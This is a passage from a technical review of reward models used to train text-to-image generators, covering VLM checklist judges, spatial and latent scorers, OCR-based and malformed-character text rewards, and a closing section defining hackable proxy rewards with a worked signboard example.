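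A mistake by the judge about whether an object exists therefore also affects the questions that depend on that answer. One prompt described the god Vishnu under a peepal tree. Gemini 3 Flash found the tree when it received the questions one at a time, but not when it received them all in one list. In the second case, the rule cancelled three more questions, about the leaves, the bark and the sunlight. The two methods gave the same answer to 93.8% of questions, so such disagreements are fairly rare.

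Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the dependencies, adding PickScore to both rewards, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,000 prompts. The generator trained without dependencies won 45.8% of comparisons against the full method, and one trained with 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects are present, won 46.6%. Win rates in the main experiments varied by about one percentage point between random seeds, so both effects are probably real but modest.

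Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% on new prompts, while training on HPSv3 alone lowered it by about 14%. Training on the checklist did not raise PickScore or HPSv3, so the team's main recipe combines it with a preference reward. On the Arena-T2I Hard benchmark, which has 310 long prompts with about 30 questions each, this combination raised the share of satisfied questions from 0.328 to 0.405, compared with 0.353 for PickScore alone. Gemini 3 Flash graded the benchmark, while Qwen3.5-27B supplied the training rewards, so the gain does not come only from errors specific to the training judge.

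### Ten criteria for each prompt

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter list of criteria, without dependencies. For each prompt, OpenAI's VLM o4-mini proposes about ten criteria several times, with the order of the suggested topics shuffled, and then selects the ten most important from the combined pool. These can cover counts, attributes, positions and lettering, as well as style and visual quality. The same model marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward is the average of the ten marks.

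The researchers trained four generators with this reward and several alternatives. Two of them, based on the language models Phi3 and Qwen2.5, are autoregressive, meaning they produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces words. The table shows overall GenEval scores.

| Generator | Before training | CLIP similarity | HPSv2 | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.847 |
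| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.524 | 0.567 | 0.556 | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.852 | 0.794 | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.852 | 0.802 | 0.897 |

This training did not use GenEval's detector, so these gains are better evidence of improved composition than a high GenEval score from a model trained on GenEval itself.

Counting improved for three of the generators, with Phi3 rising from 0.456 to 0.613, but the small Qwen2.5 model stayed at about 0.25. Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors by the judge, which miscounted tangled bicycles and overlapping zebras, especially in poor images. Those errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judge's verdicts contained some useful information about counts. When it kept the best four of eight images from the untrained Qwen2.5 model, the selected images scored 0.375 on counting. The training captions may have specified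 numbers too rarely.

### Twenty rules learned from votes

The average of a checklist gives every criterion the same weight, although people may care about some much more than others. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learned the weights from human choices. Their rules are general and apply to every prompt, so the prompt is an input to the judge but does not change the list. For each rule $j$, the score $p_j$ is the probability that the VLM assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image satisfies it. The reward is

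$$r(x,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j\, p_j(x,c)$$

To find the rules, the team showed Gemini 3 Flash pairs of images with the human verdict and had it explain the choice and extract reusable rules. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, then scored both images in every pair under every candidate rule. The team fitted a weight for each rule by logistic regression on the differences between the two images' scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a short weighted sum in place of a neural network. The fit adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero.

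Suppose only two rules remain, one about the requested objects with weight 2 and one about natural anatomy with weight 1. Image A scores 0.9 and 0.6 on them, and image B scores 0.4 and 0.8. The reward is 2.4 for image A and 1.6 for image B, so the predicted chance that a person picks image A is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%.

After each fit, the method finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly, prompts Gemini to identify what the rules missed, and adds the new rules before fitting again. Ten rounds used 256 training pairs. The method relied on more human data than those pairs, since an existing reward model helped choose informative pairs and a separate set of pairs determined which round to keep.

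On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the rules raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.5% to 62.5%. Most of this increase comes from breaking ties. Without the rules, the model often gave both images the same score, and its accuracy is 58.0% if each tie counts as half correct. HPSv3 reached 59.4% on the same test, as did Qwen3-VL-8B when it was given both images together to compare. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy was 71.4% with the rules and 70.8% with direct comparison, a difference well within chance for 1,000 pairs.

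Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the rules and tested it on two benchmarks that measure how well images follow instructions. TIIF-Bench has a short and a long version of each prompt. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 600 prompts, each containing one to ten requirements for a VLM to check. The table compares rules learned from the HPSv3 dataset with the HPSv3 reward model.

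| Benchmark | Before training | HPSv3 | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 65.3 | 68.8 | 71.6 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 62.7 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.0 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 62.6 | 66.9 |

On the short UniGenBench++ prompts, the layout score rose from 73.1 to 76.9, while the attribute score hardly changed. General rules cannot list the objects in a particular prompt, so the judge has to infer what "all requested objects" means. Thirty annotators compared four versions of the generator and preferred the one trained with the rules 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance, but they saw images for only 20 prompts.

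### How reliable the answers are

For RubricRL, ten annotators examined 1,000 criteria written for 100 prompts. They found that 98.1% of the criteria were consistent with the prompt and 0.95% contained an invented requirement. The judge's verdicts on images matched human ones in 94.8% of cases. These percentages do not measure what the criteria leave out. Ten criteria per prompt, some of them about visual quality, are unlikely to cover a typical Arena prompt with 18 separate requirements.

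A judge can also be fairly accurate overall and still say yes too often. Ban and colleagues compared VLM judges with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 images. The correct answer was yes for 70% of the questions, so a judge that always said yes would be 70% accurate. Gemini 3 Flash reached 93.0% and Qwen3.5-27B reached 91.9%. Qwen3-VL-32B was about 5 points less accurate, and nearly all of its mistakes were incorrect yes answers. It accepted 99% of the requirements that an image met, but also 51% of those that an image failed. If a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, meeting a requirement raises its average score by only 0.48, about half as much as with a perfect judge. The two better judges still accepted 15% to 19% of failed requirements.

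A judge with 92% accuracy that answers 18 questions per image gets about 1.5 wrong. If two images in a training group differ in only one requirement, these errors can reverse their ranking, unless the judge makes the same mistakes on both. The errors also tend to be about how things are arranged. In the Vishnu image, Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly confirmed that the sword, the conch and the bow were in the specified arms.

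The choice of questions also adds noise. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the checklists for their benchmark and scored 11 commercial generators again. Averaged over all prompts, the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.99, and no generator moved by more than one rank. For a single prompt, the correlation between the 11 images' old and new scores averaged only 0.67. The lower figure is the relevant one for training, which compares images made from the same prompt. Wang and colleagues report that human rankings of generators on UniGenBench++ agree closely with those of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but averaging over 600 prompts removes much of the error that training would encounter.

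### A judge trained on spatial mistakes

General VLMs are weakest at judging images when the prompt describes how several objects are arranged. Tang, Feng and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model, SpatialScore, to judge these arrangements (*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, 2026).

Their dataset has 80,000 pairs of images. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt describing a scene with many spatial relations and then changed one or more of them. One prompt puts a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and the altered version swaps them. The same generator made an image from each version. In training, both images are matched with the original prompt, so the image from the altered prompt is the wrong one. People discarded pairs in which the image from the original prompt contained a spatial error or both images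 had the same layout.

The same generator makes both images, so neither should be consistently more attractive, and the network cannot fit the pairs from visual appeal alone. The SpatialScore data, unlike CrossPairs, compare two images for one prompt, as reinforcement learning does.

SpatialScore starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Like HPSv3, it represents each score by a mean and a standard deviation. Tang and colleagues tested it on 365 new pairs made in the same way.

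| Model | Correct image ranked higher (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 47.9 |
| PickScore | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 60.2 |
| VQAScore | 60.3 |
| HPSv3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untuned | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 |
| SpatialScore | 95.8 |

SpatialScore and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only two or three pairs, too few to show that either is better. SpatialScore also had the advantage of training on the same three generators and the same kind of prompt. Its large improvement over its starting model is much clearer evidence that the training data helped.

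The team then trained FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore as the reward and compared it with a version trained with GenEval's detector. VLMs graded the results, and the table gives the percentages for spatial requirements.

| Test | Before training | GenEval detector | SpatialScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 76.9 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 75.8 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts, left–right and up–down | 81.9 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
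| UniGenBench++, long prompts, depth | 74.2 | 40.5 | 80.1 |
| DPG-Bench, a set of long prompts | 87.1 | 74.2 | 93.2 |

Training with the detector as the reward improved the generator on short prompts but made it much worse on long ones. The detector may not be the cause, because the GenEval version trained only on short templates, while the SpatialScore version trained on detailed scenes. Training with the detector on longer prompts would separate the two explanations, but it would require a reliable way to extract the requirements from those prompts for the detector's rules to check.

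Training FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore also improved skills that SpatialScore's data did not target. On GenEval's short prompts, the model's score rose from 0.70 to 0.88 for counting and from 0.45 to 0.66 for giving two objects the right colours. Its score for relative position rose only from 0.19 to 0.37, which is surprisingly low for a generator trained on spatial relations.

### Scoring an image before it is finished

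DeFlowCritic, Khan and colleagues' scorer for partly denoised latents, learns to judge composition from prompts that misdescribe an image to different degrees. The training set has 5,007 images that GPT-Image-1.5 generated from templates for counts, colours, positions and attributes. People removed the 25–30% of images that contained errors or looked poor. Each remaining image is paired with its true prompt, which has a target score of 1, and four to seven altered prompts with lower targets. For an image of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the target is 0.75 if the prompt gets one colour wrong, 0.5 if it gets both wrong, and 0 if it names two different objects.

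The scorer is an adapted copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which already processes noisy latents together with text. If it outputs $s$ for a prompt with target $y$, the main loss is

$$-\,y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when $s=y$. A second loss penalises prompts ranked in the wrong order, and more heavily when their targets are far apart. The third is the ordinary flow-matching loss on the true prompt, which keeps the network close to its original task.

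With graded targets, the scorer correctly ordered 99% of prompt pairs whose targets differed. With a target of 0 for every false prompt, it could still pick out the true one but ordered only 74% of those pairs correctly.

Khan and colleagues compared the scorer with a VLM by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on the same data, with the noisy latents decoded into images. The next table shows how often each model scored the true prompt above all the false ones for 240 new images. The noise level runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1,000 (pure noise).

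| Noise level | Qwen3-VL, untuned (%) | Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned (%) | DeFlowCritic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 465 | 58.4 | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| 602 | 22.7 | 85.1 | 96.7 |
| 707 | 12.7 | 77.6 | 95.8 |
| 780 | 5.2 | 67.2 | 91.0 |

Like other tests with a fixed image, this one does not show that the scorer can rank several images made from one prompt, but a selection experiment does. With eight candidates per prompt, selection by DeFlowCritic raised the GenEval 2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 18.1 to 24.1, while selection by CLIP similarity reached 22.0 and needed 44% more denoising passes. As a training reward, DeFlowCritic raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 19.1 to 25.8, and a second scorer, built on FLUX.1-dev, raised that generator's score from 21.4 to 28.5. When the team froze the copied network and trained only a small output layer, the scorer found the true prompt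 for only 29% of images, and training on it lowered the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 3.3.

DeFlowCritic also learned to prefer the look of GPT-Image-1.5's images, although this preference was not in its labels. Khan and colleagues collected images that a VLM had judged fully correct, so that they differed only in appearance. DeFlowCritic scored the GPT-Image-1.5 images 0.97 on average and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images 0.82. Training therefore rewards the generator partly for resembling GPT-Image-1.5. In these experiments the resemblance came with higher HPSv3 scores, but a developer who wants a different style would be working against the reward.

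### Cost and errors compared with a detector

| Reward | Work per image | What it can check | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval detector | One detector pass, plus CLIP for colours | 80 kinds of object, counts, ten colours, four positions | Rejects correct objects that are partly hidden or in unusual settings |
| Arena-T2I Hard checklist | One call to a VLM with 27 billion parameters | Anything a yes/no question can describe | Accepts some missing details |
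| RubricRL | Ten verdicts from a commercial VLM | Ten criteria per prompt | Miscounts overlapping objects |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 20 calls to a VLM with 8 billion parameters | 20 general rules | Weights reflect one set of voters |
| SpatialScore | One pass through a model with 7 billion parameters | Mainly spatial relations | Tested on the generators it learned from |
| DeFlowCritic | One pass per scored step, with no decoding | Objects, counts, colours, positions | Favours the look of its training images |

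This flexibility requires considerable computation. Kao and colleagues estimate that their 20 calls take about 21 times as much computation as one pass through a VLM reward model and over 3,000 times as much as a CLIP-based reward. Ban and colleagues typically ran their judge on 40 GPUs and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself on eight.

With recent generators, GenEval's detector mostly errs by rejecting correct images. A VLM judge handles hidden objects and unusual settings better, but it more often marks a requirement as met when it isn't, so the reward doesn't train the generator to fix the missing detail.

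## Rewarding legible text

A prompt for a sign that says "GARDO" specifies every letter, so the reward can be calculated exactly once the text in the image has been transcribed. Developers usually do this with an optical character recognition (OCR) program, a neural network that transcribes text in photographs and scans.

### Counting the edits

The standard OCR reward uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the transcription into the requested text. If this number is $N_e$ and the requested text has $N_{\text{ref}}$ characters, the reward is

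$$r = \max\Big(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\Big)$$

If the program reads "GARDQ", one substitution gives "GARDO", so the reward is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. A missing letter ("GARD") or an extra one ("GARDOO") gives the same reward. If the sign shows the word three times, the transcription needs ten deletions, and the formula would give −1, but the floor raises this to 0. Without the floor, one image covered in stray text could distort the advantages of its whole group, as the image of eight dogs did in the counting example.

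Liu and colleagues took this formula from the report on Seedream 2.0, an image generator from ByteDance. They had GPT-4o write 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each for a sign with a given text. Their "text accuracy" is the average reward on the test prompts, not the share of signs without mistakes. Flow-GRPO raised it from 0.59 to 0.92. If every sign had ten letters and one of those letters was wrong, the average would be 0.90. *DualHeads* (2026), which trains generators that need only a few denoising steps, uses the same task and reports reaching 0.92 with four steps.

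### Word order, extra text and confidence

Comparing two strings works for one short sign, but a poster may have several blocks of text, and the OCR program may return them in a different order from the prompt. If the text in the prompt is "HOT TEA" and the transcription is "TEA HOT", the edit distance is 6 out of 7 characters and the reward is only 0.14, although both words are right.

Matching individual words solves this problem. An algorithm pairs each requested word with a word from the transcription so that the total edit distance over all pairs is as small as possible. Any unpaired word counts as a full error, whether it is missing from the image or was never requested. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with both versions of the reward, using PP-OCRv5, a recognition model from the open-source toolkit PaddleOCR. On the paper's measure of how well the image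 matched the requested text, word matching raised the score from 0.602 to 0.644. However, it ignores word order, so "DOG BITES MAN" and "MAN BITES DOG" get the same reward.

Developers disagree about whether to penalise extra text. Xie, Ye and Chen (2026), in *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward*, give the full OCR reward whenever the requested text appears anywhere in the transcription. This avoids penalising a poster for an added price, but it also allows a line of gibberish under the title. The lack of a penalty matters when developers also train on a preference reward, which can encourage garbled text that nobody requested.

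Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *VAR RL Done Right*, also use the recognition program's confidence in each word, a number between 0 and 1. Their reward is

$$r = \text{completeness} + \text{similarity} - \text{penalty}$$

Completeness is the share of requested words that appear exactly as written, with each word weighted by its confidence. If a word appears several times, only the lowest confidence counts, so repeating it doesn't help. Similarity gives credit for near misses. It matches each requested word to the closest transcribed word and multiplies their similarity by the confidence. The penalty compares the letters in the whole transcription with those in the requested text, regardless of order, and grows as more letters are missing or extra.

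Suppose the program reads a one-word sign with a confidence of 0.9. A correct "GARDO" earns 0.9 for completeness and 0.9 for similarity, a total of 1.8. "GARDQ" earns nothing for completeness and $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ for similarity, minus a small penalty. One wrong letter therefore removes more than half of the reward, compared with a fifth under the standard formula, so the generator has a stronger incentive to correct the last wrong letter in a word.

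Sun and colleagues used this reward to train NextFlow, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates an image at successively higher resolutions. NextFlow's word accuracy on CVTG-2K, a benchmark whose images contain several separate texts, rose from 55% to 78%. Qwen-Image, an open 20-billion-parameter generator, scored 83%. The reward's share of NextFlow's gain is unclear because the team also changed the training algorithm and did not test a version trained with the standard formula.

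### Text rewards in published models

Several published image generators have used OCR rewards. *TextRefine* (2026), a paper on text in product posters, lists four from 2025: Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, which learned to render Chinese and English text; X-Omni, whose reward targets long texts; and BLIP3o-NEXT.

In May 2026, *Lance* described a model that both understands and generates images. Its reinforcement learning stage uses 20,000 prompts, with PaddleOCR as the reward model. The stage is also meant to improve composition, but PaddleOCR only reads text, so any such improvement would be a side effect.

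*PromptEcho* (2026) trained an in-house generator of shopping posters with a reward from a VLM instead of an OCR program. The VLM was prompted to read the marketing text and sort it into titles, subtitles and selling points. The share of posters with entirely correct text rose from 68% to 75%. This share is a much stricter measure than average edit distance, and probably closer to what a shop needs.

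### Why bad lettering can score full marks

Developers train OCR programs to recover text from worn signs, unusual fonts and poor scans. The programs therefore learn to recognize a letter in many different shapes, which makes them bad at judging whether a generator drew it properly.

Zhu and colleagues describe two ways in which this inflates the reward. An OCR program may transcribe a letter with a missing stroke as the intended letter, because the rest of the word makes that letter likely. The edit distance is then 0 and the reward is 1. The program may also skip a blurred or distorted patch of text. If the prompt included that text, the reward falls, as it should. But if the patch is gibberish that wasn't in the prompt, the penalty for extra text doesn't apply.

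VLMs also guess at characters they can't read. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions in *Seeing is Believing?* and tested whether VLMs would transcribe the readable characters and leave gaps for the rest. GPT-4o scored 30% on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22%. Guessing doesn't fully explain these low scores, since GPT-4o did worse on clear characters (23%) than on unclear ones (36%). However, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B to report what was unreadable raised its average to 58%, so the tendency to guess depends partly on training. The test used documents, and text in generated images may be damaged in different ways.

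During reinforcement learning, these errors remove the signal for better lettering. Suppose a group has four correctly spelled posters, two of which have broken letters. If the OCR program reads all four correctly, they get the same reward, and the generator learns nothing about the broken letters. Weighting words by confidence would help only if the program were less confident about malformed characters. *TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearly malformed Chinese character that PP-OCRv6, a newer PaddleOCR model, gave a confidence above 0.99.

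### TextPecker's labels and formula

TextPecker, released in February 2026, replaces the OCR program with a model trained to detect malformed characters. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, to transcribe an image and put a marker in place of each character that is too badly formed to recognise. A different marker replaces each English word whose letters are too merged to count. The team also trained a version based on InternVL3-8B.

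The training set has 1.4 million samples, each a whole image or a single region of text. About 690,000 come from image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. An OCR program first transcribed each one, and annotators then marked characters whose strokes were blurred, warped, missing or extra.

Annotation alone could not cover Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters that can each be malformed in many ways. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that represents a character as a series of strokes and damages it by deleting strokes, swapping the positions of two strokes, or inserting strokes from another character. The program places damaged and intact characters on varied backgrounds, which added about 550,000 samples with damaged text and 180,000 with intact text.

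After training on the annotated images alone, the Qwen version recognised 84% of correct Chinese characters, down from 95% before. With the synthetic samples added, it recognised 97%. Its F1 score for detecting malformed Chinese text, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.76 to 0.93.

The reward has two parts. The structural score depends on the share of malformed characters. If the transcription has $N_P$ characters, of which $N_a$ are malformed, then

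$$S_Q = \operatorname{clip}\Big(1-\omega\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\omega$ to 5 because a good generator produces few malformed characters, but each one is easy to notice. The score reaches zero when a fifth of the characters are malformed.

The semantic score uses word matching. Let $T$ be the requested words, $P$ the transcribed words, $M$ the best pairing between them, and $U$ the number of words without a partner. Then

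$$S_E = 1-\frac{\sum_{(t,p)\in M}\text{NED}(t,p)+U}{\max(|T|,|P|)}$$

where NED is the edit distance between two words, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The full reward gives both parts equal weight:

$$R = 0.5\,S_E + 0.5\,S_Q$$

Suppose a sign has four five-letter words, all readable, but one of its twenty characters is malformed. An ordinary OCR reward is 1. TextPecker's structural score is $1 - 5 \times 1/20 = 0.75$. Its semantic score is also below 1, because the marker replaces the malformed letter in the transcription and counts as an edit. One word therefore has an NED of 0.2, which makes the semantic score $1 - 0.2/4 = 0.95$. The reward is the average of the two scores, 0.85.

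### How well TextPecker finds malformed text

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could correctly count the malformed characters in an image. They treated an answer as correct if it was between 0.7 and about 1.4 times the true number. The table shows F1 scores for whole images.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
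| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| TextPecker (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.86 | 0.93 |

PP-OCRv5's score of zero is unsurprising, since it is designed to output characters and has never learned to mark malformed ones. The low scores of GPT-5 and Gemini are more informative, because their instructions explained how to mark them.

TextPecker also benefited from a test set made in the same way as its training data. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which supplied none of the training images, the InternVL3 version scored 0.75. Its score fell to 0.57 on highly stylised lettering, where deliberate distortions are hard to tell from mistakes. A generator trained on this reward could therefore learn to avoid decorative lettering that people would accept.

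### What training with TextPecker changed

Zhu and colleagues trained each of three generators twice with Flow-GRPO, once with an ordinary OCR reward and once with TextPecker. The next table shows results for two of the generators on English text. GenTextEval is a set of prompts the team assembled from existing benchmarks, and TextPecker scored the images generated from them. OneIG, LongText and CVTG-2K are outside benchmarks, and their original scores, shown here, come from ordinary OCR programs and VLMs.

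| Test | Scored by | Before training | OCR reward | TextPecker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FLUX.1-dev** | | | | |
| GenTextEval, structure | TextPecker | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| GenTextEval, match to the text | TextPecker | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 |
| OneIG | Benchmark | 0.567 | 0.754 | 0.845 |
| LongText | Benchmark | 0.613 | 0.736 | 0.811 |
| CVTG-2K | Benchmark | 0.491 | 0.778 | 0.777 |
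| **Qwen-Image** | | | | |
| GenTextEval, structure | TextPecker | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| GenTextEval, match to the text | TextPecker | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| OneIG | Benchmark | 0.871 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| LongText | Benchmark | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| CVTG-2K | Benchmark | 0.834 | 0.893 | 0.899 |

In the GenTextEval rows, the model that supplied the training reward also graded the results, so any error in that model that the generator learned to exploit would raise both the reward and the score. The outside benchmarks avoid this problem. For FLUX.1-dev, they show clear gains over the OCR reward on OneIG and LongText, but no real difference on CVTG-2K. For Qwen-Image, the results with the two rewards are within a point of each other on all three. However, these benchmarks rely on models that fail to detect malformed letters, so they could miss a real improvement in the lettering.

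The structure rows show that the plain OCR reward works better on English than its blind spots suggest. The evaluation sets $\omega$ to 1, so the score is one minus the share of characters that TextPecker marks as malformed. For FLUX.1-dev, this share fell from 33% to 2.4% with the OCR reward and to 1.2% with TextPecker. The OCR reward probably works well here partly because a deformed Latin letter often looks like a different letter, so the OCR program misreads the word and the reward falls.

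Part of TextPecker's advantage comes from word matching, which an ordinary OCR reward can also use. On GenTextEval, FLUX.1-dev's score for matching the text was 0.117 higher with TextPecker than with the OCR reward. Word matching accounts for 0.042 of this difference, better transcription for 0.058 and the structural score for 0.017.

The two ways of measuring sometimes conflict. On CVTG-2K, the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with the TextPecker reward had an original score 8.3 points higher than the version trained with the OCR reward, but its TextPecker semantic score was 7.8 points lower. Zhu and colleagues attribute such conflicts to OCR-based metrics overrating malformed text. That explanation is doubtful here, because the two versions had almost the same TextPecker structural score (0.944 and 0.943).

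TextPecker adds little training time. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 100 steps took 5.5 hours with TextPecker and 5.4 hours with PP-OCRv5. Zhu and colleagues found that training for text alone, with either reward, made the rest of the image worse.

### Partial credit for Chinese characters

A malformed Chinese character usually still looks more like the intended character than any other, so an OCR program reads it as correct. A reward that marks each character only as right or wrong also gives no credit for fixing part of a character.

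Xie and colleagues address the second problem with IDSpect, a reward that breaks each character into its components and their arrangement. For example, the character 好 ("good") becomes three tokens: a symbol for "side by side", then 女 and 子. The team trained a recognition model to output these tokens directly from the image. Its million training images contain random strings of characters, in which rare characters appear about as often as common ones, so the model cannot rely on guessing a likely word.

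If $C$ is the number of matching tokens, $D$ the number in the requested text and $\hat D$ the number read from the image, the structural reward is

$$r_{\text{IDS}} = \frac{2C}{D+\hat D}$$

Suppose a generator draws 女 correctly but replaces 子 with a different component. Two of the three tokens match, so the reward is $4/6 = 0.67$. If both components are wrong but still side by side, the reward is 0.33. If an OCR program misreads the character in both cases, an ordinary OCR reward is 0 each time. IDSpect averages the structural reward with the OCR reward.

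Chen and colleagues' TextVerifier is given the intended character and checks only whether the image shows it correctly. For each character, it stores ten typical examples of correct writing as feature vectors and measures how far the generated character is from the nearest one. To learn to recognize small errors, it trained partly on pairs of images from early and late versions of another generator that was being trained to render text. Both versions drew the same character in the same place, but the early one got the strokes wrong more often.

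TextVerifier reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 7,358 Chinese characters from generated images, 642 of which people had marked as wrong. TextPecker reached 0.59, and PP-OCRv6's confidence reached 0.53 even with the best possible threshold. Chen and colleagues built both the test and TextVerifier, and TextPecker uses a broader definition of malformed text that includes blur. Even so, the result shows a weakness in TextPecker as a reward, because it flagged 8% of the correct characters while finding 76% of the errors. If those false alarms were spread evenly, a flawless text of twenty characters would have an average of 1.6 false alarms and a structural score of about 0.6.

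Both teams trained Qwen-Image. The table combines their results for Chinese text with those of Zhu and colleagues.

| Reward | Structure, scored by TextPecker | Match to the text, scored by TextPecker | LongText, original score | Correct characters, judged by TextVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.920 | 0.812 |
| OCR alone | 0.953 | 0.874 | 0.967 | 0.822 |
| TextPecker | 0.973 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.919 |
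| IDSpect | 0.979 | 0.911 | 0.972 | – |
| TextVerifier | – | – | – | 0.915 |

The last column is the best evidence that TextPecker improves the shape of Chinese characters, because it uses a rival team's model, TextVerifier, as the judge. By this measure, training on OCR alone hardly helped, while training with TextPecker more than halved the share of wrong characters. TextPecker also did slightly better than training with TextVerifier as the reward, even though TextVerifier was the judge.

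IDSpect also beat TextPecker on TextPecker's own scores, by about one point. However, Xie and colleagues trained only their own version and copied the results for the OCR and TextPecker rewards from the earlier work, so differences in the training set-up could account for the gap.

### Long texts

Dividing by the length of the text reduces the penalty for each mistake as the text gets longer. A wrong letter lowers the reward by 0.2 in a five-letter word but by only 0.005 in a 200-character paragraph. If every character had an independent 99% chance of being right, the average reward for such paragraphs would be 0.99, but only 13% of them would have no mistakes.

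TextVerifier's reward partly corrects for this by giving extra weight to the worst character in the image. The structural part, which makes up 80% of the reward, is 90% the average score over all characters and 10% the score of the worst one. In a paragraph of 200 characters, one completely malformed character lowers the reward by about 0.08, more than twenty times as much as if only the average counted.

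*TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each image for eight defects: no text, misshapen characters, missing words, extra words, wrong words, missing letters, extra letters and wrong letters. The reward is the share of checks that find no defect, with no division by length. "GARDQ" has one wrong letter and scores 7/8, as does a whole page with one wrong letter. But a page with one wrong letter in each of ten words also scores 7/8, so fixing nine of those words would not raise the reward.

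Cui and colleagues measured the results with a separate OCR model. The share of images with exactly the right set of words rose from 17% to 20% for FLUX.1-dev and from 53% to 56% for Z-Image-Turbo, a fast open generator. People who compared the images also preferred those from the trained models, both for the accuracy of the text and how well it fitted the scene. Dense text remained difficult for the trained Z-Image-Turbo, which got every word right in 72% of images with plain text but only 30% of academic images. The average similarity between its text and the requested text fell only from 0.91 to 0.86.

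Training raised FLUX.1-dev's score on the English part of LongText from 0.64 to 0.68 and Z-Image-Turbo's from 0.93 to 0.94. These gains are weaker evidence because Qwen3.5-9B both supplied the training reward and read the text in the images for this test. On the Chinese part, FLUX.1-dev's score rose only from 0.022 to 0.028 and Stable Diffusion 3.5's stayed at 0.05, probably because neither generator produced enough correct Chinese text to learn from during reinforcement learning.

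## What happens when a reward is optimised too far

Training on a reward that measures only part of image quality can raise the score while the images get worse. For example, an OCR reward does not depend on the background of a sign, and a detector's count is the same whether a dog has four legs or five. Researchers have measured this effect for preference, composition and text rewards.

### The definition of a hackable proxy

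He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. Let $R$ be the true reward, which here means people's judgement of an image, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. $J(\pi, R)$ is the average of $R$ over the images that generator $\pi$ produces. The proxy is hackable with respect to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

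In words, at least one generator achieves the highest possible proxy score and is still worse than the untrained model by the true reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it, and the generator can produce three images.

| Image | OCR reward | True reward | Share from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good picture, one wrong letter | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B: good picture, correct word | 1.0 | 1.0 | 39% |
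| C: blurred and noisy, correct word | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1% |

The reference model's average true reward is about 0.75. A generator that always produces image B and one that always produces image C both have a perfect OCR score, but the second has a true reward of only 0.3, so the OCR reward is hackable. The definition requires only that such a generator exists, and by that standard almost every reward in this field is hackable. How far training moves a generator towards image C has to be measured separately.

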